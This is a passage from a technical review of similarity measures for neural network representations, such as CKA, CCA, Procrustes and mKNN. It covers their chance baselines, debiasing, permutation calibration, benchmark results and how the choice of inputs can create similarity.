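As s grows, this falls to 1/10. For d variables the limit is 1/√d, or about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096.

| Stretch s | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Procrustes similarity here is 1 minus half the squared distance between matrices scaled to norm 1. It approaches the same limit as CKA, but more slowly, because it depends on s, while CKA depends on s². If the data are Gaussian, RSA with Euclidean distances falls to about 0.08. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, mKNN falls nearly to its chance baseline, because inputs that are close in the stretched coordinate are rarely close in all 100 coordinates.

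SVCCA with a 99% cutoff appears to do better only because it discards most of Y. Once s passes 99, the stretched variable holds over 99% of Y's variance, so SVCCA keeps only that variable, which is almost perfectly predictable from X. The score would be the same if the other 99 variables in Y were noise.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that stretching a direction changes what a network learns, so they would not call CKA's low score a mistake. But the score is a false negative for testing whether one representation determines the other. Rescaling every column to the same variance helps in this example, but not if the stretch runs diagonally across several columns. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, would always undo the stretch. However, it turns linear CKA into CCA, up to a constant, which brings back CCA's problem with wide layers.

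### Unrelated data that look similar

Now let X and Y be independent, each with d independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. The true covariance between any variable in X and any variable in Y is 0, but the sample covariance is rarely exactly 0 because it is computed from a finite number of inputs, n. Its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the expected cross-covariance energy, the sum of the squared sample covariances, is d²/(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves the general version, in which the product of the two widths replaces d².

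The denominator of CKA contains the covariances within each representation. The d variances have an expected square of 1 + 2/(n − 1), and the d(d − 1) covariances between different variables have an expected square of 1/(n − 1). Together they come to d(n + d)/(n − 1). Dividing the first total by the second gives

linear CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

This is 0.5 when d = n and 0.89 when d = 8n. Much of the agreement comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, which hold each input's dot product with itself. In a wide random representation, these diagonal entries are about d, while the dot products between different inputs are typically about √d in size. Both tables therefore have large diagonal entries, whatever the networks compute.

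The inflation continues when the representations are related. Suppose each variable in X has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in Y and none with the other variables. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25. Repeating the calculation above for n inputs gives approximately (0.25n + d)/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, the results are:

| Width d | CCA, mean square, unrelated | Linear CKA, unrelated | Linear CKA, correlation 0.5 | mKNN, k = 10, unrelated |
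|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

At the largest width, CKA is 0.89 when there is no relation and 0.92 when there is a moderate one. The CCA column averages only the correlations that can be nonzero. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, mean CCA peaked near d = n and then fell roughly as n/d, as expected when averaging over all d variables if at most n − 1 correlations can be nonzero.

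Real layers are usually less inflated than their width suggests, because their variables are correlated. If the variances along a representation's main directions are λ₁, λ₂, …, then its effective dimension is

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension γ equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. When the variances are unequal, γ replaces d in the Gaussian calculation. A layer with 4,096 variables and an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.80 if its variables were independent.

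mKNN has a much simpler baseline. If Y is unrelated to X, an input's k neighbours in Y are a random selection from the n − 1 other inputs. On average, k²/(n − 1) of them are also among its k neighbours in X, which is a share of k/(n − 1). Width does not appear in the formula, and the researcher chooses k, so one can hold the baseline constant across models. RSA's baseline is also close to 0, since it leaves out the diagonal and, like any correlation, subtracts the average.

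### What the true value is

The score of 0.5 at d = n is too high if each network has only those d variables, because CKA would fall to 0 with more inputs. It is too low if the variables are a sample from a much larger population of neurons, because CKA would rise to 1 with more neurons. In an unlimited population of independent Gaussian neurons, all inputs are equally distinct from one another, so both networks have the same table of similarities. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Centered Kernel Distance* to show that the limit of CKA can depend on whether the number of inputs or the number of neurons increases first.

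The first view suits most artificial networks, because a researcher can record every neuron in a layer. The second fits brain recordings, which capture only a small fraction of the neurons in a region.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Even for unrelated networks, the highest of many scores will be above average. Gröger and colleagues prove that if random scores have average μ and typical spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most μ + 3σ√(ln M). This bound holds even if the pairs are not independent. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, the search is equivalent to one over fewer independent pairs.

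Their simulation compared two unrelated sets of random layers, with 8 variables for every input. The maximum CKA between a layer in one set and a layer in the other was higher with 128 layers in each set than with 2. For data like these, depth should matter much less than width, because the standard deviation of CKA is only of the order of 1/(n + d), or about 0.001 for 128 inputs and 1,024 variables. Depth could matter more in real networks, where layers differ in effective dimension and a search may just pick out the pair with the highest baseline.

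### Debiased CKA

One way to correct CKA is to remove the diagonals. Let K and L be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with every diagonal entry set to 0, write ΣK for the sum of all entries of K, and likewise for other matrices. The debiased measure replaces the agreement between the tables with

[ΣᵢⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + ΣK ΣL/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σ(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term adds up the products of matching entries, as before, and the other two correct for each table's averages. The denominator uses the same formula to measure each table's agreement with itself. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about 0.

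*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 variables with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 variables. The approximation above, adapted to unequal widths, predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Ordinary CKA did rise steeply with width, while the debiased version stayed near 0.

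They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same images. One dataset used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) on three people viewing 720 images. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, on three people viewing 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled which recording belonged to which image, or replaced the recordings with random numbers.

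Ordinary CKA was high for the random numbers. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct images than after shuffling, and for MEG it did not differ. Debiased CKA was about 0 in both controls and in the MEG comparison, but positive for some fMRI regions. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers. This pattern is good evidence that the correction recovers a real correspondence, although the debiased scores were small.

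Alex Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general pattern common to brain recordings. Effective dimension may be a simpler explanation. Shuffling the images leaves the covariances between brain measurements, and therefore the chance baseline, unchanged. Random numbers have a higher effective dimension and so a higher baseline. In a further control, random data with the same means and standard deviations as the recordings still scored like pure noise. This fits the explanation, because the variables were still independent.

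Adding noise can also raise ordinary CKA, because noise raises effective dimension. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this effect for noise added to averages of token representations, and a similar rise after shuffling. Debiased CKA did not rise in either case.

Removing the diagonals corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about 1 + (γ − 1)/Q when Q neurons are recorded from each of two populations with effective dimension γ. With 200 neurons and an effective dimension of 300, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40. The paper's estimator also leaves out terms that pair a neuron with itself, and it recovered the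 correct value of 1 in simulations.

No estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case. Xiong and colleagues prove this with two networks. In the first, every neuron has the same response pattern. In the second, each neuron has that pattern with probability p and an unrelated pattern otherwise. The true CKA between them is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). A sample gives information about p only through the number of neurons with the first pattern, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so the average cannot equal it for all p. A similar argument rules out an unbiased estimator of squared Procrustes distance.

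Xiong and colleagues study an alternative called centered kernel distance, which subtracts the two tables instead of dividing by their sizes. Its square does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's variance falls as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. The drawback is that multiplying all of a network's activations by 2 changes the distance.

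### Permutation calibration

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues' permutation calibration instead estimates the chance baseline from the data, and works for any measure with a known maximum. With 200 permutations and a 5% significance level, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X meets a random input in Y, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
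3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

A perfect score remains 1. The p-value is (1 + k)/201, where k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, so it cannot be smaller than about 0.005. If X and Y are unrelated and the inputs can be shuffled freely, the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5% of the time. Clustered inputs cannot be shuffled freely, so this limit is not guaranteed for them.

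In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.5, the rescaled score (s − b)/(1 − b) is 0.25 at every width, where b = d/(n + d) is the baseline. This is the value CKA would have with unlimited inputs. The procedure uses a threshold slightly above the average baseline, so calibrated scores are slightly below 0.25.

When the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, the calibration has to take the same maximum. For each of 200 repetitions, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all pairs and records the highest. The threshold then comes from these 200 maxima and the observed maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result is not enough, because if 100 independent pairs each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass.

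Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on simulated Gaussian and heavier-tailed data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 variables, using 200 permutations. For unrelated representations, the calibrated versions of CKA, the CCA family, Procrustes, RSA and mKNN all scored about 0, and false positives occurred at most 5% of the time. When the representations shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When noise made the signal undetectable, uncalibrated scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to about 0.

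Calibrated CKA also agreed closely with debiased CKA. This supports both corrections, because calibration relies on shuffling the data while debiasing is derived algebraically. The simulations are less informative about scores between 0 and 1 for other measures, because those scores have no agreed true value. Xiong and colleagues also object that a resampled baseline does not correct for a biased sample of inputs or neurons. For example, calibration cannot correct a score that is too low because the recording missed most of the neurons.

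### Why dependence is not determination

Both corrections compare the data with unrelated representations. Rejecting independence shows that X carries some information about Y, but not that X determines Y. With 4,096 inputs, a correlation of 0.2 between two scalar variables is about 13 standard errors from 0, so calibration would almost certainly detect it, even though a linear prediction from X explains only 4% of the variance in Y. In the three-bit example, where X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), neither X nor Y determines the other, but linear CKA is 0.5 and would stay close to 0.5 after calibration with enough inputs.

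A calibrated score of 0 does not rule out determination either. In the squaring example, calibrated linear CKA would usually be 0 although X determines Y. Gröger and colleagues also got calibrated CKA scores of 0 when they fed the same Gaussian inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. Here the zero is useful, because each network's activations determined the other's on the sampled inputs only in the trivial sense discussed earlier.

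Even a significant score of known size can be ambiguous. Given enough inputs, linear CKA would be 0.1 for the 100 variables with one stretched coordinate, where each representation is an exact linear function of the other. It would also be 0.1 for two single variables with a correlation of 0.32, where a linear prediction leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. Fitting a linear map and testing it on new inputs would distinguish the two cases.

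## Tests on trained networks whose relation is known in advance

In a simulation, researchers can choose the function that links X and Y and check whether a measure detects it. They can't do this for two networks trained separately, so they test measures using weaker facts they know about the networks, such as whether two layers have the same position, whether two models perform equally well, or whether two models had the same kind of training.

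None of these facts implies that either network's variables determine the other's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines shared function precisely, which makes it possible to compare the two relations. It calls two networks' variables X and Y functionally similar for a task T if neither adds information about T once the other is known, so that I(Y;T|X) and I(X;T|Y) are both 0. If T is the input itself and both networks are deterministic, this condition holds exactly when X and Y determine each other. Variables that determine each other are therefore functionally similar on every task whose answer depends only on the input.

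However, two representations can predict a variable equally well even though neither determines the other. In the three-bit example, this is true of X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C) when the variable is A. A low score for this pair would correctly reflect that neither determines the other, but it would be wrong by the standard of a functional test, because both predict A equally well.

### Matching layers across random seeds

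Kornblith and colleagues introduced a simple check along with CKA in 2019. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often the two layers were in the same position.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
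| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. One version of CCA did much worse, so it must have been systematically biased toward the wrong layers. Differences in width are a likely cause, because CCA's chance baseline rises with width. Results from the same check on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, support this explanation: every measure beat guessing, and the mean squared version of CCA was among the best. Part of CKA's large lead on the image network is therefore probably due to that network's uneven widths. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) later repeated the check on five ResNet-18 networks, and both CKA and a modified version of it matched every layer correctly on average.

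This test relies on knowing each layer's position, but two layers in the same position may share only part of their content. Kornblith and colleagues found that their networks shared mainly the high-variance directions. The last hidden layer had 64 variables, but the shared part had only about 10 dimensions, as many as there were classes. CKA can pair such layers correctly every time even if the other 54 or so dimensions have no counterpart.

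### Changes that affect function and changes that do not

A measure scores well on layer matching if it ignores differences due to the random seed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also asked whether a measure responds to important changes. They focused on CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

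The first comparison was between pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. According to CKA, layer 7 was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell between the two, separating layers only once they were four or five apart.

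In a second test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between two seeds. They also measured how accurately a linear classifier could tell from the remaining components whether a film review was positive. Its accuracy was 80% with the full layer, and guessing would give 50%.

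| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 components in BERT's last layer were left. This happened because a few high-variance directions can determine the CKA score, as in the earlier example of two networks that share a single variable.

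The deletion test is unusual because the relation between the variables is fully known. A linear map turns the original layer into the reduced one, but no linear map recovers the original. CKA and Procrustes distance are symmetric, so they cannot show this difference. Linear regression would show it, because it would fit perfectly in only one direction.

Ding and colleagues turned these intuitions into a numerical benchmark. They collected many representations, measured how well each supported some ability, and used the best one as a reference. A measure did well if representations further from the reference by that measure also tended to support the ability less well. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

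| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and seed | Judging sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed | Judging sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Resisting word-overlap shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Handling antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
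| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Handling numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance ranked first in only one row but never below second. Its average was 0.58, slightly above 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On image networks, Procrustes distance and CKA were nearly tied at 0.30 and 0.31. PWCCA could not be used there because the layers had more variables than there were inputs.

The fourth row shows that some variation between seeds is meaningful, which changes how one should read the first test. It covers 100 BERT models that started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though the researchers computed them on ordinary sentences. A measure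 should therefore be sensitive to some of this variation.

A difference in accuracy only loosely indicates a difference in representation, because two models can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Ding and colleagues chose the best model as the reference partly because two weak models may be weak in different ways.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested far more measures. Their benchmark applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests:

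- **Accuracy difference.** Among ten models that differ only in their seed, do less similar pairs differ more in accuracy?
- **Output difference.** Do less similar pairs differ more in the probabilities they give to each class?
- **Label randomisation.** Some groups of models learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. Are models more similar within a group than between groups?
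- **Shortcuts.** The groups differ in how reliably an artificial cue in the training data gave away the label.
- **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

The table shows results for five measures, first for BERT on film reviews and then for ResNet18 on a 100-class set of photographs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mKNN, divides the number of neighbours that two representations share by the number that appear in either list.

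| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | SVCCA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.38 / 0.19 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.02 / 0.21 |
| Label randomisation | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.91 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.99 |
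| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.94 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three show how well a measure distinguishes pairs in the same group from other pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random scores would give about 0.17 with five groups of five models and about 0.44 with two, so some of the values for BERT may be little better than chance.

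Across all models and tests, CKA ranked first for language, Jaccard similarity for images, and second-order cosine similarity, another neighbour-based measure, for graphs. CKA ranked only eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance finished in the top half in every domain, as Ding and colleagues' results would suggest. Distance correlation, which resembles CKA but compares distances between inputs instead of dot products, came closest to leading in all three domains. It ranked second for language and images and third for graphs, although it did badly on some individual tests.

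Small choices in preparing the data also changed the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in that one first scales both representations to the same overall size. On label randomisation with BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86.

Many of the differences between measures are too small to interpret. Ten models make only 45 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. The benchmark also uses only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order.

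A high score on some of these tests is also only weak evidence that a measure detects a relation between variables. On label randomisation with graph networks, the uniformity difference statistic scored 0.90, compared with 0.66 for CKA and 0.43 for Jaccard similarity. This statistic summarises each network with a single number for how evenly its representations are spread out, then compares the two numbers. Shuffling the inputs of one network would not change the difference, so the statistic cannot show whether one network's variables predict the other's.

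Networks that memorise random labels may well arrange the inputs in unrelated ways but with a similar overall spread. If so, a good test of determination should give such pairs a low score, which the benchmark would count as an error. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that two models with identical behaviour may work differently inside.

The test of layer order has a similar difficulty. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer is a function of the one before it, so the first layer determines the tenth as completely as it determines the second. A measure that perfectly detected whether one layer determines another would give both pairs the same score and fail the test. But the farther apart two layers are, the harder it is to predict one from the other with a simple function.

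### A rerun with several layers at once

Khandait and Gerken (2026) ran new measures on both benchmarks in *From Layers to Networks*. They turn each layer's table of similarities into a random walk between inputs that is more likely to step to similar ones. They then multiply the walks of several layers together and compare the two networks' products using CKA or distance correlation, so one score covers several layers.

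On Ding and colleagues' two hardest tests, the CKA version raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. On ReSi's test of output differences, the distance correlation version reached 0.74 for SmolLM2, a larger language model than BERT, compared with 0.57 for the best of the 24 original measures. For BERT, neither version got above 0.40 on that test, where a neighbour-based measure had already reached 0.56. Results on graphs were mixed.

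Layers spread across the whole network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in outputs. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing the layers to suit each test, and a researcher comparing two unfamiliar networks would not know which layers to choose.

### Identifying a network from its activations

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and take the highest-scoring network as the best model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. They compared the target with six candidates, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a vision transformer. One candidate always had the same architecture and training data as the target,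 usually with a different random seed. To imitate the limits of brain recordings, they used only 3,000 units from each target layer.

For most target layers, linear regression gave the correct architecture the highest score. But for several layers of three of the six targets, a wrong architecture scored highest. For some layers of ResNet18, for example, it was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks, so a neuroscientist relying on the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the target worked.

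CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for the targets tested, but some other architectures came close, even when the target was an MLP-Mixer and the correct candidate was a copy with identical weights. The margins grew when the researchers used every unit in the target layer. Identification was worse with images of texture and noise than with more natural images.

Han and colleagues also removed the target's own architecture from the candidates and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes for 15 of the 54 target layers, and regression showed none for 10. The class that appeared more similar to the target could therefore depend on which networks a researcher included.

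These results are good evidence against inferring architecture from similarity. They are weaker evidence about whether one network's variables determine another's, because only the architectures are known for certain. If a recurrent network and ResNet18 learned much the same variables from the same photographs, a high score between them would be correct. The same limitation applies to *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which found that measures with stricter alignment, such as those that allow only rotations, separate families of models better than looser ones. The paper acknowledges that the expected grouping rests on human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge.

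Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different seed. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, because a second AlexNet is clearly more similar to the first than a monkey's brain is.

### Changing CKA without changing function

The tests so far use networks as training left them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, instead looked for changes that would mislead CKA. Their main theorem takes a representation X and moves some of the inputs a distance c in one direction to give Y. As c grows,

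linear CKA(X,Y) → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √γ.

Here X has been centred, ρ is the share of inputs that stay put, m is their mean representation, v is the average squared length of all the representations, and γ is the effective dimension of X.

The limit is usually small. As the gap widens, nearly all the variance in Y comes from the split between moved and unmoved inputs, so CKA measures how much of X's structure that split explains.

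In one simulation, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and altered data soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. The original and altered data still determine each other exactly, because one can tell which cube a point came from and undo the move. Kernel CKA fell similarly unless the kernel was narrow enough to ignore all but the closest points.

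A single outlier can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, moving one typical point far enough would reduce linear CKA to about 0.0007. This is an extreme case, because in a trained CIFAR-10 network the point had to move thousands of units. Moving a whole class lowered CKA towards 0 over a much shorter distance, although the researchers had chosen a direction in which the same linear classifier could still separate the classes.

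They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original network classified 85.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 85.5% after CKA was raised between all layers and 85.4% after it was lowered between all layers. Other versions had similar accuracy but produced heat maps of CKA scores in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. In the network with high CKA between all layers, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify how to change the scores.

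The retraining experiments preserve the network's function, so they do not show whether the layers before and after still determined each other. The two cubes are a stronger test of this because the relation is exact. Neither shows how often such changes happen in practice, only that they can. Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may never occur in many applications. However, they cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs, so outliers sometimes matter in ordinary training.

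CKA can also be high when networks have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though their filters looked quite different and were not equally useful for classification.

### Noise optimised to a high score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a reference dataset according to one measure. As the score rose, they checked whether a linear decoder could extract the variables that mattered for the task.

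The reference data came from recordings of monkeys' neurons rather than from artificial networks. In one experiment, a cue told the animal whether to judge the colour or the motion of moving dots, and the cue could be read from the activity of its neurons. The researchers optimised noise to raise its CKA score against these recordings. The score came close to 1, but the noise never encoded the cue as clearly as the neurons did. The same happened with linear regression when the researchers neither penalised large weights nor tested the fit on new data.

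Also, no fixed score counted as good. For Procrustes similarity, rescaled here as an angle, a score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the information about the cue in one dataset, but another required more than 0.8.

Cloos and colleagues explain the weakness of CKA by calculating how much the score falls when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. The drop in CKA is roughly proportional to the square of that component's variance, whereas the drop in a related measure, normalized Bures similarity, is proportional to the variance itself. Suppose a dataset has two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and the task depends on the smaller one. If noise replaces the smaller component, CKA is still 0.99, normalized Bures similarity is 0.90 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.71.

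Cloos and colleagues also optimised two measures at once to find which combinations of scores were possible. In the dataset they examined, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but Procrustes scores could vary widely when the CKA score was high. This supports Ding and colleagues' preference for Procrustes distance, at least where low-variance directions matter. But this strictness is a drawback when testing whether one variable determines another, because stretching one variable lowers the Procrustes score without removing any information.

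Optimisation can find data that ordinary training would never produce, so these experiments do not show how often high scores mislead in practice. Fitting a flexible map before comparing representations is a more common way to inflate a score. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) tested this on simulated recordings from several subjects, for which the true agreement was known. When the subjects shared all their structure, one such map raised the measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, close to the true value of 1. When they shared only part of their structure, the map raised the measured agreement above the true value.

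### Information-theoretic measures in the same tests

None of these benchmarks includes an estimator of mutual information, Information Imbalance or Chatterjee's coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues left mutual information out of their layer-matching test because of the triviality objection. That objection holds for whole layers that preserve the input, since mutual information would match them no better than chance. Khandait and Gerken's 2026 rerun of ReSi compared their new measures with the original 24 measures.

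The closest substitute in ReSi is linear regression, because the variance it explains is a form of V-information with linear predictors. It ranked tenth for images, thirteenth for language and fourteenth for graphs. This is weak evidence about information-theoretic measures in general, because a richer family of predictors might do better.

Information Imbalance would be easy to add to ReSi, since it needs only the distances between representations and ReSi's trained models are public. Two papers have already used it on trained networks, but neither shows how it would rank against the 24 measures on ReSi's models. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) applied it to networks trained with wrong labels, much like those in ReSi's label randomisation test, and suggests that it can indicate the quality of hidden layers without access to the correct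 labels. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) used it to compare layers of different image networks, citing earlier findings that it works better than CKA in deep networks.

ReSi's groups and accuracy gaps also have no direction, so they could not test the main advantage of a directed measure. Layers within one network could test it if the researcher records each layer in full. The earlier layer always determines the later one, but the reverse may not hold if the network discards information. A directed measure should therefore predict the later layer from the earlier one at least as well as the earlier from the later. Ding and colleagues' reduced layers would be an even clearer test, because the researcher chooses exactly which components to remove.

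## Similarity created by the choice of inputs

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the two networks. If the inputs fall into a few obvious groups, two networks that separate the groups can score highly even if they have nothing else in common. Calibrating the score against randomly shuffled inputs cannot reveal this, because both networks do separate the groups.

### Two networks that share only a label

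Suppose 1,000 images fall into 10 classes of 100, and each network has one variable per class. Each variable equals 10 for images in its class and 0 for other images, plus a term that depends on the background in network 1 and on the lighting in network 2. Background and lighting are unrelated in these images, and the added terms behave like independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The class therefore corresponds to the shared bit A in the three-bit example, and neither network's variables determine the other's.

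After centring, the classes vary along nine directions, with a variance of 10 in each. The squared covariances between the networks add up to 9 × 10² = 900. Within each network, the details raise the variance in those directions to 11 and give a tenth direction a variance of 1, so the squared variances add up to 9 × 11² + 1 = 1,090. Linear CKA is 900/1,090, or 0.83.

The classes are so far apart that, in both networks, an image's 10 nearest neighbours all come from the other 99 images in its class. Which of the 99 are nearest in one network is unrelated to which are nearest in the other, so mKNN is 10/99, about ten times its chance baseline. With 10,000 images, mKNN would be only 0.01, because a larger set at a fixed k compares networks at a finer scale, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle*.

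Information Imbalance is 0.10 in both directions, because the nearest neighbour in one network has an average rank of 50 in the other. Glielmo and colleagues would take two scores this low as a sign that the representations are nearly equivalent. Mutual information is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and all of it is about the label.

### Shuffling within classes

Permutation calibration normally allows any image in network 1 to be paired with any image in network 2. If a researcher shuffles images only within their own class, the shuffling preserves the match between classes and removes any finer match.

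| Measure | Correct pairing | Shuffled freely | Shuffled within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Information Imbalance | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 3.3 bits | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |

Every measure shows a clear relation when the baseline is free shuffling, but none does when the baseline is shuffling within classes. Gröger and colleagues define their calibration in terms of a group of permutations, so a researcher can restrict the shuffles this way without changing the rest of the procedure.

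Conditioning on the label gives the same answer. If X and Y each determine the class C, the chain rule gives

I(X;Y) = H(C) + I(X;Y|C).

Here the first term is 3.3 bits and the second is 0. For CKA, one can subtract each class's mean from its rows and compare what remains. This is weaker than shuffling within classes, because it removes only differences between class means. If the same classes were more spread out than others in both networks, a kernel measure could still detect that.

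Comparing one class at a time also works, but using fewer inputs raises CKA's chance baseline, so debiased CKA is a better choice than standard CKA.

Whether to discount the label depends on the question. Both networks encode it, but if both learned from the same labels, this is weak evidence that they would find the same concepts on their own. Conditioning on the whole image discounts too much, because it fixes every variable in two deterministic networks and leaves no shared variation to measure. A researcher therefore has to decide which properties of the inputs are too obvious to count.

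### Removing the similarity of the raw inputs

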